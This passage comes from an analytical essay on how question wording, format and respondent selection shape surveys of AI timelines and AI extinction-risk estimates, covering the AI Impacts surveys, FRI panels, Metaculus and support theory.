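Replacing the mean with the median has a larger effect, though mainly at the two ends of the curve. In every case Adamczewski plotted, the median curve began below the mean curve and later overtook it. In the early years a few people who give high probabilities raise the mean, and in the late years a few sceptics lower it. The median doesn't depend on how extreme these answers are, so its curve rises more steeply. The 50% year for HLMI stays close to the published one. Adamczewski's headline year, 2073, is much later mainly because he pools the HLMI answers with those on full automation of labor.

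Unlike the mean, the median also gives the same result whether it is taken across years or across probabilities. The mean of the answers people typed is 1,310 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 457,000 years for a 90% chance. Four answers of "never" among 875 people, each recorded as 100 million years, are enough to produce the second figure.

Some forecasting researchers prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds, because it responds more to extreme forecasts. If one person forecasts 10% and another lowers their forecast from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use this method without capping the extremes, since many fitted curves sit at practically 0% or 100%, and a single such curve determines the result. When he capped them, he found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly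 as if every forecast below 10% were 10% and every forecast above 90% were 90%. This is awkward because the survey asks half its respondents about exactly those two probabilities.

None of these alternatives removes the gap between the formats. They all start from the typed answers, which already disagree.

### Testing the explanations

The 2016 medians allow a closer look at where the gap opens. For several milestones, the median year in one format happens to match a date offered in the other, so the two groups' probabilities for the same date can stand side by side:

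| Milestone and date (2016 survey) | People asked for years | People asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, within 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver, within 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson, within 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon, within 10 years | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon, within 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| HLMI, within 40 years | 50% | 30% |
| AI researcher, within 50 years | 50% | 10% |

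Partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly over the options a question presents, does not seem to explain the gap between the two formats. The dates 10, 20 and 40 years divide the future into four periods, counting the time after the last date, so an even spread would give 25%, 50% and 75%. The 2023 answers of the people asked for years imply almost the same figures (23%, 50% and 77%), so an even spread would have produced almost no gap. Instead, the people asked for probabilities gave 10%, 30% and 50%. The 2016 answers on AI researchers are even further from an even spread, at 0%, 1% and 10%.

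A related mistake does push in the right direction. Some respondents may have divided 100% among the three blanks, as if each asked for the chance of HLMI arriving in that period alone. Someone who entered 10%, 30% and 60% for this reason was certain of HLMI within 40 years, but the analysis would record a 60% chance. Grace and colleagues suspected this misunderstanding and removed answers that summed to 100 if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. This would have missed anyone whose numbers always rose. But the mistake can't be the main cause, because the median answers about truck drivers were 50%, 75% and 95%, which add up to far more than 100%.

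The dates might also work as starting values. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years could take them as a hint that the researchers expect HLMI in that range. Such a hint should raise the probabilities and make the forecasts earlier, but the opposite happened.

Reluctance to type high probabilities is a better explanation. In three of the rows, people asked for years had to name a date for 90%, and people asked about that date gave 50%, 60% or 75%. But the gap is just as wide where no high number is involved. For AI researchers, people asked for years named a date for 50%, and people asked about that date gave 10%. People also weren't generally reluctant to give high numbers. In 2023, more than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople in 2073 answered 100%.

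Statisticians who collect expert judgments have long compared the two formats, and neither has proved clearly better calibrated. They have found more consistently that people give ranges that are too narrow. Ranges that people call 90% certain often contain the truth half the time or less. If people asked for years do this, their 10% date will be too late and their 90% date too early. Compared with them, people asked for probabilities should then give lower numbers for distant dates and higher numbers for near ones. They did give lower numbers for distant dates, but they put the chance of automating surgeons within 10 years at 5%, compared with 10% among people asked for years.

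Another possibility is that both groups start from zero. Someone asked for a year may begin at the present and move forward until the date feels right, while someone asked for a probability may begin at 0%, because HLMI does not exist yet, and move up. If both stop too soon, as the older account of anchoring holds, the years will be too early and the probabilities too low. This matches six of the seven rows, and in the seventh the groups agree. The two formats would then err in opposite directions, so averaging them would help. But no question in these surveys tests the idea directly.

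It isn't clear how common the effect is outside AI. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* calls the evidence modest and says that its staff had not seen the bias elsewhere. But the 2018 paper by Grace and colleagues cites two earlier psychological studies that found differences between the formats but gave no clear guidance on which is more accurate.

### A second survey that used both formats

A survey about a different event provides an independent comparison. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. They drew the researchers from the same kind of author list that AI Impacts had used in 2023. Each respondent answered in one of the two formats.

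The researchers who were asked for probabilities gave medians of 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. Those who were asked for years gave 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. The second group's probability was therefore higher for 2100, at 90% compared with 70%, but lower for 2034. A straight line between its 2030 and 2050 answers gives about 18% for 2034, compared with the first group's 25%.

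The public's answers follow the same pattern. People asked for probabilities gave 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100, while people asked for years gave 2075 as the year the probability would reach 90%.

In this survey, asking for probabilities produced a flatter curve but did not clearly push the whole curve later. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, compared the dates at which the curves reached 50%, and found no significant difference between the formats (*p* = 0.88). With a sample of this size, they would probably have detected a doubling like the one in the HLMI forecasts.

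This result is evidence against the idea that people start from zero and stop adjusting too soon, which would lower their probabilities in 2034 as well as in 2100. Overly narrow ranges explain it better, because they leave the middle of the curve in place but put the 10% date too late and the 90% date too early. Something else would also have to be lowering the probabilities in the HLMI answers at every date.

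Doubts about whether the event will ever happen may account for part of the difference at the far end. Dreksler and colleagues required people to name a year, with no option to answer "never", and warn that this may have made those forecasts earlier and less reliable. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Anyone who believes that can't consistently name a year by which the chance reaches 90%, because it never rises above 75%.

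AI Impacts accepted "never" as a typed answer, but only about four of the 875 people asked for years gave it for HLMI, judging from the mean of 457,000 years. People asked for probabilities could express the same doubt by typing a low number for the last date, and at least 15% of them gave HLMI no more than a 10% chance within 40 years. If many of the people asked for years had similar doubts but named a year for 90% anyway, their curve rises too high, and the 90% dates would be the least trustworthy part of the fixed-probabilities answers.

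The choice of dates could also explain why the two surveys differ. Dreksler and colleagues asked about the present, ten years ahead and 2100, whereas AI Impacts asked about HLMI only up to 40 years ahead. The 2016 questionnaire said 40 by mistake instead of 50, the figure it used for the other milestones, and AI Impacts kept the error so that later surveys would stay comparable. As a result, its surveys can't be used to tell whether the HLMI forecast depends on the dates in the question. To find out, researchers could ask one random group about 10, 20 and 40 years and another about 20, 40 and 80 years, then compare the two groups' answers for 20 and 40 years.

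## Tasks, occupations and competing definitions of AGI

Asking for probabilities instead of years moved the 2023 forecast of HLMI by 17 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks opened a gap four times as wide, and a gap of this kind has appeared in every round that AI Impacts has published:

| Survey round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
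| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The FAOL date is also much less stable. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by the next round, while the HLMI date moved by one year and then 13. Fewer people answered the FAOL question (774 in 2023, against 1,714 for HLMI), and the averaged FAOL curve is so flat that a small change in people's probabilities moves the date by decades. When Adamczewski recalculated the curve with the published method, it reached 50% in about 2110 and 80% in 2843.

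Comparing probabilities for the same date avoids this problem, but the gap remains. Among people asked for the probability within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The median for FAOL within 50 years was 10%, the same as for HLMI within 10 years.

### The wording of the two questions

The definitions of HLMI and FAOL are nearly identical apart from the words "task" and "occupation". Both include instructions to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think of feasibility.

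On a plain reading, FAOL can't come later than HLMI. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. FAOL should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any date. FAOL is also easier to satisfy because it requires only that the machines "could be built", not that they can already do the work.

Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable, and there is a case for that. "Every task" ought to include deciding what to do next and noticing when something has gone wrong, because workers do both. But someone who takes "task" to mean a short, well-specified piece of work might leave these out, and so expect machines to do every task long before they could do a whole job.

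The two blocks of questions also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the definitions:

- Only the HLMI block asks respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".
- Only the FAOL block begins with other forecasts. Respondents first said when machines could fully automate the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to go.
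- Because of the slip in the 2016 questionnaire, the last date offered is 40 years ahead in the HLMI block and 50 in the FAOL block.

Unlike "high-level machine intelligence", which describes a machine, "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy. This name may lead people to forecast adoption, despite the instruction not to.

### Which difference could open the gap

The assumption about science makes HLMI a slightly different event, because it excludes wars and collapses that would stop research, but this difference is far too small to explain the gap. For 20 years ahead, the mean probability was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If disruption accounted for the whole gap, respondents would have to expect about a 65% chance (1 − 12.3 ÷ 34.7) of a disruption severe enough to block full automation. Their other answers contradict this. In the same FAOL block, without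 the assumption, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50.

Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. The occupations that respondents expected to be automated last are evidence against this. Computer and mathematical work was the most common answer, with 91 responses, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners had 56 and management 49.

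The preliminary questions are a more plausible explanation. FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable, so its date depends on the slowest one, and respondents had just been asked to think of an occupation that would be slow to automate. HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task, so its date also depends on the slowest one, but nothing prompted the HLMI respondents to think of a slow task. They may have read "every task" as "most tasks".

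One result in the survey suggests that they did. Other respondents, drawn at random from the same pool, forecast when AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and their combined answer was 27 years, or 2050. That is later than the date for HLMI, which covers every task. AI systems solved problems of this kind in 2026, so the 2050 date was wrong, but the two forecasts were already inconsistent when people made them.

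Nobody knows how many respondents forecast when full automation of labor (FAOL) would be adopted instead of when it would become feasible, a mistake the 2026 scenario analysis also made. A respondent who made this mistake could reasonably give a date in the next century.

Most of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is probably a framing effect. The two events as written differ little, and the largest difference should make FAOL come earlier. The remaining explanations are the order of the questions, the label and the respondents' own interpretations. To measure how much each contributes, researchers could ask some people about HLMI after the four occupations and others about FAOL without them. Until then, there is no good reason to prefer either date as a measure of what AI researchers believe. People asked about HLMI probably gave too little thought to the hardest tasks, and people asked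 about FAOL may have dwelt on the hardest jobs.

### The date that people quote

The abstract of the 2023 survey paper gives both dates, but people who cite the paper mostly repeat one. Adamczewski looked at the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar results for works citing it. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. If those six had each chosen at random between the two questions, all of them would have chosen HLMI one time in 64. The sample is small, and writers may have taken the figure that comes first, but readers of those six articles would not learn from them that the survey also produced a date in the 22nd century.

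Other forecasters also see HLMI estimates from surveys. The background text that Metaculus (2023) placed above a question on "weakly general" AI cited a survey in which half of AI researchers expected an even chance of HLMI by 2040 and 20% put that point at 2100 or later. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, one team explained its forecasts partly by citing the AI Impacts survey and its HLMI date of 2059, first published for the 2022 round. The explanation, collected in Hadshar's write-up of the tournament's AI timelines with the Forecasting Research Institute, doesn't mention the survey's later date of 2164 for FAOL. Forecasters can thus start from a survey answer that depends heavily on question wording they haven't seen.

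Adamczewski's remedy is to publish a single curve. He pools the answers to both questions, resampling the smaller FAOL group so that each question counts equally, and takes the median. The pooled curve gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He would rather people quoted the 20% and 80% dates than the 50% date, because a single year hides the forecast's uncertainty. Respondents also disagreed with one another, with a quarter giving a chance below 1% for 2048 and a quarter giving more than 60%.

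Pooling the two wordings stops people from choosing the date they like, but the resulting date, 2073, is not the answer to any question in the survey. It depends on giving the wordings equal weight, and adding a third would change the date again. Adamczewski is only moderately confident in this step.

### Newer questions about AGI

More recent forecasts mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Each organiser therefore writes its own and decides who will judge whether AGI has arrived.

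The Forecasting Research Institute put such a question to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question's definition covers only non-physical work and requires a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, whereas HLMI and FAOL require machines to be cheaper than people.

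The question asks whether, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, so forecasters had to predict the panel's judgment as well as the technology. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave such a majority an 80% chance. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

These dates are conditional on AGI happening, which matters when comparing them with others. If an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, their overall probability reaches 50% only when their conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those points puts the overall 50% date at about 2057. This estimate treats the separate medians as one person's forecasts, but it shows that quoting 2050 alone makes the experts sound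 more confident than they were.

A footnote in the institute's own summary adds to the confusion by defining AGI as a commercial system that exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a higher standard of performance than the 90th percentile, but a lower standard of breadth, since it requires the vast majority of tasks overall rather than 90% of the tasks in every occupation.

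A much earlier date comes from a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of AI safety leaders and others who work on existential risk. The median respondent, out of 59, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045.

The summit organisers borrowed their definition almost word for word from FAOL, including the instruction about feasibility. The main change is that machines need to be able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy instead of all of them. Yet their date is 83 years earlier than the FAOL date. Dropping the slowest tenth of roles should bring the date forward a good deal, especially if the slowest occupation is what pushed FAOL back. AI also progressed for more than two years between the surveys. But the biggest difference is who responded.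 People who expect AGI in 2080 seldom make AI safety their career, so a meeting of AI safety leaders leaves most of them out.

Including physical work apparently made little difference to this group. One respondent would have given a date only one to three years earlier if the question had covered computer jobs alone.

The 2022 tournament had two AGI questions with different criteria. In one, forecasters gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. In the other, they estimated the date of "advanced AI", defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (in which judges try to expose the machine), answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

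Metaculus also uses checklists. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked about the easier milestone. The harder one, for "general" AI, includes the two-hour adversarial test and adds robotics tasks, such as assembling a model car from instructions. In autumn 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. The median for general AI has since moved to April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

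The table compares the questions. For Bostrom's judgment, the 50% dates come from linear interpolation between the probabilities for 2050 and 2100.

| Question and date asked | What has to be true | Judge | Forecasters | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | None | AI researchers | 2047 |
| FAOL, October 2023 | The same for every occupation | None | AI researchers | 2116 |
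| Bostrom affirms AGI, 2022 | Whatever Bostrom accepts as AGI | Nick Bostrom | Tournament superforecasters; experts | About 2077; about 2056 |
| "Advanced AI", 2022 | One system passes four tests | Published results | Tournament superforecasters; experts | 2060; 2046 |
| Panel AGI question, April–May 2026 | System beats strong professionals at non-physical work | Majority of the panel | Panel experts; superforecasters | 2050; 2047, if before 2100 |
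| Summit survey, February 2026 | Machines can automate over 90% of roles | None | AI safety leaders | 2033 |
| General AI, November 2026 | One system passes a checklist that includes robotics | Metaculus | About 1,900 platform users | April 2030 |
| Weakly general AI, autumn 2026 | One system passes an easier checklist | Metaculus | About 1,800 platform users | September 2027 |

Most pairs in this table differ in several ways at once. The panel and the summit surveyed people less than three months apart and got dates 17 years apart, but they used different definitions, judges and respondents. The summit's definition includes physical work, which should make its date later, but lets a tenth of roles lag behind, which should make it earlier. The panel's date and the one for Metaculus's general AI question are 20 years apart, and the definition, judge and respondents differ there too. A reader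 who sees "experts say 2050" and "forecasters say 2030" can't tell whether the two groups disagree about AI or are talking about different things.

### Comparisons that hold something fixed

The two Metaculus questions come closest to differing only in their definition of AGI. They have nearly the same number of forecasters, probably with a large overlap, and Metaculus resolves both. In autumn 2026, the median date for the question with the harder checklist was three years and two months later. This gap reflects a difference between the events being forecast, and the harder one should have the later date.

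In the tournament, the four-test date was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. The date for Bostrom's agreement was about 17 years later for superforecasters and 10 years later for experts, although a curve that rises faster in its early years would shrink both gaps. In both groups, different numbers of people answered the two questions. Between 12 and 15 experts answered the Bostrom question and 23 or 24 answered the one about the tests, so some of the gap may come from who chose which question.

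Hadshar also reports a survey of the participants after the tournament, which avoids this problem. The same 78 superforecasters and nearly 60 experts answered two questions in one sitting. For AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or a transformation of similar depth, the median superforecaster gave 13% and the median expert 25%. For "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which world GDP exceeds 115% of its previous peak, the medians were 3.8% and 16%. Changing only the definition changed the superforecasters' probability more than threefold.

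Those answers were reasonable, since the two definitions describe different events. But the same survey also asked about the GDP event directly, without calling it transformative AI, and gave people until 2100. An event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, and yet all the medians fell:

| | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same GDP growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
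| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| Experts on AI | 15% | 5% |

If every person's two answers had been consistent, no median could have fallen, so many respondents must have reacted to the label. People who read "transformative AI" probably thought of AI that transforms the world and paid less attention to the GDP threshold, while those who read only about GDP thought of economic history. This is a framing effect in the strict sense, but the survey may show a larger effect than the tournament would have, because participants had no incentive for accuracy and did not discuss their answers. Only 23 AI experts answered.

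Forecast dates also differ between groups of people using the same definition. The superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the experts' on the four-test question and about 21 years later on the Bostrom question. By 2026 that order had reversed on the panel, where the superforecasters' date was three years earlier than the experts'. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria of the Metaculus question. Its 23 traders at one point had an expected year of 2036, which is a mean rather than a median.

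Most comparisons also involve forecasts made at different times. Two AGI forecasts made a year apart can differ by decades even when the question and the platform are the same. According to Anthony's question page, the general AI question, with its wording unchanged, had a median of June 2033 in October 2025, when the weakly general question stood at October 2027. In June 2026, Metaculus showed February 2033 for general AI, and by November the median had dropped almost three years. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the same forecast had moved even further, from mid-2057 to October 2031, within a year.

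FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) deals with this by comparing named forecasters' views with their own earlier ones. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. But the chart places all the forecasters under one definition, that machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, and its author admits that this is a stretch for some. The changes in each person's forecast are therefore more reliable than the differences between people's forecasts.

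The dates in the 2023 survey are now the oldest AI researcher forecasts in wide use, and progress since then suggests they were too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. This is a reason to distrust 2116 more than 2047, but the evidence is indirect because none of the forecasts he scored concerned the automation of every task or every occupation.

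## Four ways of asking AI researchers about extinction

The AI Impacts survey also varied the wording of its questions about how likely AI is to end in disaster for humanity. This changed the average answer by a factor of about two at most, far less than the 750,000-fold gap between the public's answers given as percentages and those given as "1 in X".

In 2023, each respondent received one of three questions at random and typed a probability. The first asked for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of power for humanity. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

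A fourth question went to everyone. It told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues report these results:

| Question | Answers | Mean | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
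| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| Worst of five outcomes, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

None of the four questions was about extinction alone. The "5% chance of extinction" that people quote from this survey also covers futures in which humanity survives but is disempowered, or suffers something else comparably bad.

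### A narrower event with a higher probability

Extinction caused by humanity's inability to control advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances. Another kind would be someone using a perfectly obedient AI to design a virus that kills everyone. So nobody with coherent views can think extinction from loss of control is more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the group asked about loss of control should have given answers no higher than the group asked about AI advances, apart from chance. Instead, its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher and its median was twice as high.

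Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The answers had standard deviations of 23 and 26 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661), or about 1.2 points, and the gap is 2.7 times that. The same reversal appeared in 2022, when the 149 people who answered about AI advances gave a mean of 15.7% and a median of 5%, and the 162 who answered about loss of control gave a mean of 20.5% and a median of 10%.

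The doubled median makes the effect look larger than it is. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% straight to 10% once more than half of them answer at least 10%. That share was 47% in the first group and 51% in the second.

Psychologists call this kind of reversal the "conjunction effect". According to *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, people consistently rate a combination of conditions as more probable than one of the conditions alone, and there is no generally accepted explanation. *The Bayesian Sampler* describes an example in which participants estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "ing" and how many had "n" in sixth place. They gave the higher estimate for "ing", although every seven-letter word with that ending has "n" in sixth place. The ending makes words easier to think of, and the phrase "inability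 to control" may similarly make a catastrophe easier to think of.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler turned this idea into a formal account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description *A* has a support, *s*(*A*), which is the strength of the evidence for it that the person has in mind. The judged probability that *A* is true rather than *B* is

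P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) ÷ (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

The theory also assumes that when an event *H* consists of two separate parts, *H*₁ and *H*₂,

*s*(*H*) ≤ *s*(*H*₁ or *H*₂) ≤ *s*(*H*₁) + *s*(*H*₂)

People judge "homicide" no more likely than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", though both cover the same deaths. Naming the parts may remind people of cases they had overlooked or make some cases more prominent. In one experiment, people estimated that natural causes account for 58% of American deaths. Others, who estimated the causes separately, gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attacks and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

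Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) told 115 people that a student was majoring in one of four subjects and asked how likely each subject was. Only seven people gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. Earlier studies had found the same pattern among physicians and options traders.

Support theory allows the survey's reversal but does not predict it, because the second wording names only one part of the event. If the support for "no such catastrophe" is 100 under both wordings, the means of 16.2% and 19.4% correspond to a support of about 19 for "future AI advances" and 24 for "human inability to control". The theory's inequality requires only that the first figure not exceed the second plus the support for all other routes to catastrophe, and 19 is already below 24. An AI researcher who reads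 "future AI advances" may think first of better translation or medical imaging, whereas the second wording describes a way AI could cause a catastrophe.

Some evidence goes against the theory. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 students general descriptions of events or versions that named one example. The students' mean probability estimate was 56% for the general description, 57% when the example was typical, and 45% when it was untypical. In earlier work, students had rated death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" as less likely than death from a natural cause. The researchers concluded that people who read a general description already think of its typical cases.

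Loss of control is arguably the typical AI catastrophe, at least among people who follow the debate, so on this account naming it should have made little difference. Perhaps many respondents didn't follow the debate, since only about a tenth had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If so, the gap between answers to the two wordings should be smaller among those who had. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so someone could check this.

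Some respondents may also have misread the second wording as "if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" That is a different event with a higher probability, and we can't tell from the survey how many people answered that question instead.

### Adding a time limit

The 100-year version adds a time limit to the first wording without suggesting a cause, so it tests whether any added detail raises the answers. Its mean was 1.8 points lower than the first wording's, the direction logic requires, since extinction within 100 years can't be more likely than extinction at any time. A difference of that size could be chance, but the share of people giving at least 10% also fell, from 47% to 41%, and chance would rarely produce that drop. The median stayed at 5%. This fits the idea that naming a cause raised the answers to the second wording, though one comparison is weak evidence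 for a general theory.

It is harder to say whether the mean fell far enough. The ratio of the two means, 14.4 to 16.2, implies that respondents placed about nine tenths of the risk before 2123. That is reasonable for someone who expects HLMI in 2047 but odd for someone who expects full automation of labor in 2116, only seven years earlier. Respondents without a time limit may already have had the next century or so in mind. A version limited to 20 years would be a better test, because anyone paying attention to the limit should give a much lower number.

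### Listing the other outcomes

The largest gap is between the three direct questions, where the average answer was 16.6%, and the five-outcome scale, where the average for the worst outcome was 9%. Nearly everyone answered both kinds of question, so differences between respondents can't explain the gap.

Some differences between the events would raise the scale's estimate relative to the direct questions, and others would lower it. Assuming HLMI should raise the probability of disaster, and "extremely bad" can include disasters other than extinction and disempowerment. But the scale leaves out catastrophes caused by less capable AI, and some respondents may have regarded disempowerment as only "on balance bad". To explain the whole gap, these two exclusions would have to make up almost half of the risk reported in the direct questions, which seems like too much.

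Support theory offers another explanation, predicting that people judge an event less likely when its alternatives are described in more detail. The direct wordings leave "no catastrophe" as a single undescribed alternative, while the scale names four alternatives. Brenner and Koehler explain in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* that lumping alternatives together weakens their support and so inflates the judged probability of the remaining possibility.

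*Medicine in words and numbers* reports a similar effect in medical diagnosis. Participants judged the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "other", or of a longer list that split "other" into specific diagnoses. The probabilities added up to more than 100% with both lists, and the total was higher with the longer one. AI Impacts required answers to total 100%, so any probability that the four milder outcomes gained had to come from the worst one. Partition dependence could add to the effect, because an even split gives catastrophe 20% on a five-outcome scale and 50% on a yes-or-no question.

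The choice of question also affects whether researchers appear to have become much less worried. On the scale, the mean for the worst outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of people giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the direct questions barely changed. The mean for AI advances went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for loss of control went from 20.5% to 19.4%. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of its questions in 2023, which may have contributed to the drop on the scale.

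### An example that changed nothing

Extra words don't always change answers, even within this survey. AI Impacts added bias in AI models to the examples of AI safety research for one group of respondents, and the two groups' views on the priority of that research differed by only 0.03 standard deviations (*p* = 0.56). With 1,329 respondents, the test would probably have detected a difference of 0.15 standard deviations or more, but it could have missed one of about 0.13, the gap between the first two extinction wordings.

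There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect here. The definition already had four examples, including long-term existential risks, and respondents chose among five options ranging from "much less" to "much more". Someone who already thinks society should do more of this research could read a fifth example and still give the same answer.

### A Harvard audience and a median of 40–60%

A 2026 survey used nearly the same words as the first question, but the median answer was about ten times as high. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a March 2026 talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the talk. Their median answer beforehand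 was "40–60%", compared with 5% among the AI researchers in 2023.

The wording was not the only thing that differed:

- The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, whereas AI Impacts had written to published researchers and described its topic only as the future of AI progress.
- Two years and five months of AI progress separated the surveys.
- The Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. This changes the event, because it excludes futures in which governments step in.
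- The audience chose from seven ranges, each with a label such as "unlikely" or "roughly a coin flip", instead of typing a number.

The ranges alone could have raised the answers. A researcher who would have typed 5% had to choose "5–20%", which Kestin and Soares count as 12.5%. The middle option of the seven was "40–60%", and people who had no idea may have chosen it. But nobody in the audience was asked the original question, so the survey can't separate the effect of the ranges from the effects of the other three differences. Kestin and Soares list all four differences and do not present the gap as an effect of wording.

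In the same survey, 93% of the audience agreed before the talk with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When the same wording was used with other groups, 70% of American voters agreed in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey. These differences suggest that the choice of respondents matters a lot, though the surveys also took place in different years.

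The audience answered the extinction question again after the talk and discussion, with the same wording and ranges. The median rose to "60–80%", and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. This 6.4-point increase was twice the gap between the researchers' answers about AI advances and about loss of control. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The shift can't be a framing effect, because the question stayed the same. It may reflect the arguments people heard, or social pressure to agree with the speaker.

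## Three ready-made scenarios for 2030

In the summer of 2025, the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave its members three scenarios, each several paragraphs long, describing slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Panelists then forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of AI progress at that date.

The scenarios, which Murphy and colleagues print in full, describe what AI can do and leave adoption aside. A capability counts only if some AI system has it about as reliably as human professionals in 2025, at a computing cost no higher than their salary. This is a selection:

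| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at PhD-student level, but few original solutions to hard problems | Rapid improvements to solar cells or fusion components, with human assistants | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | Better than every human freelancer |
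| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
| Cars | None can drive everywhere a person can | Some can | They can, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

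The instructions told panelists to go by the overall fit, since progress might be slow in some areas and fast in others. In December 2030, the institute plans to ask the panel, or a similar group of experts, which scenario fits best.

The average expert predicted that 28% of the panel would choose the slow scenario and 23% the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The original report presented the 28% and 23% as the chances that those scenarios would happen. It also described the slow scenario as a plateau near current AI capabilities, with few improvements.

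### A menu that starts well above 2025

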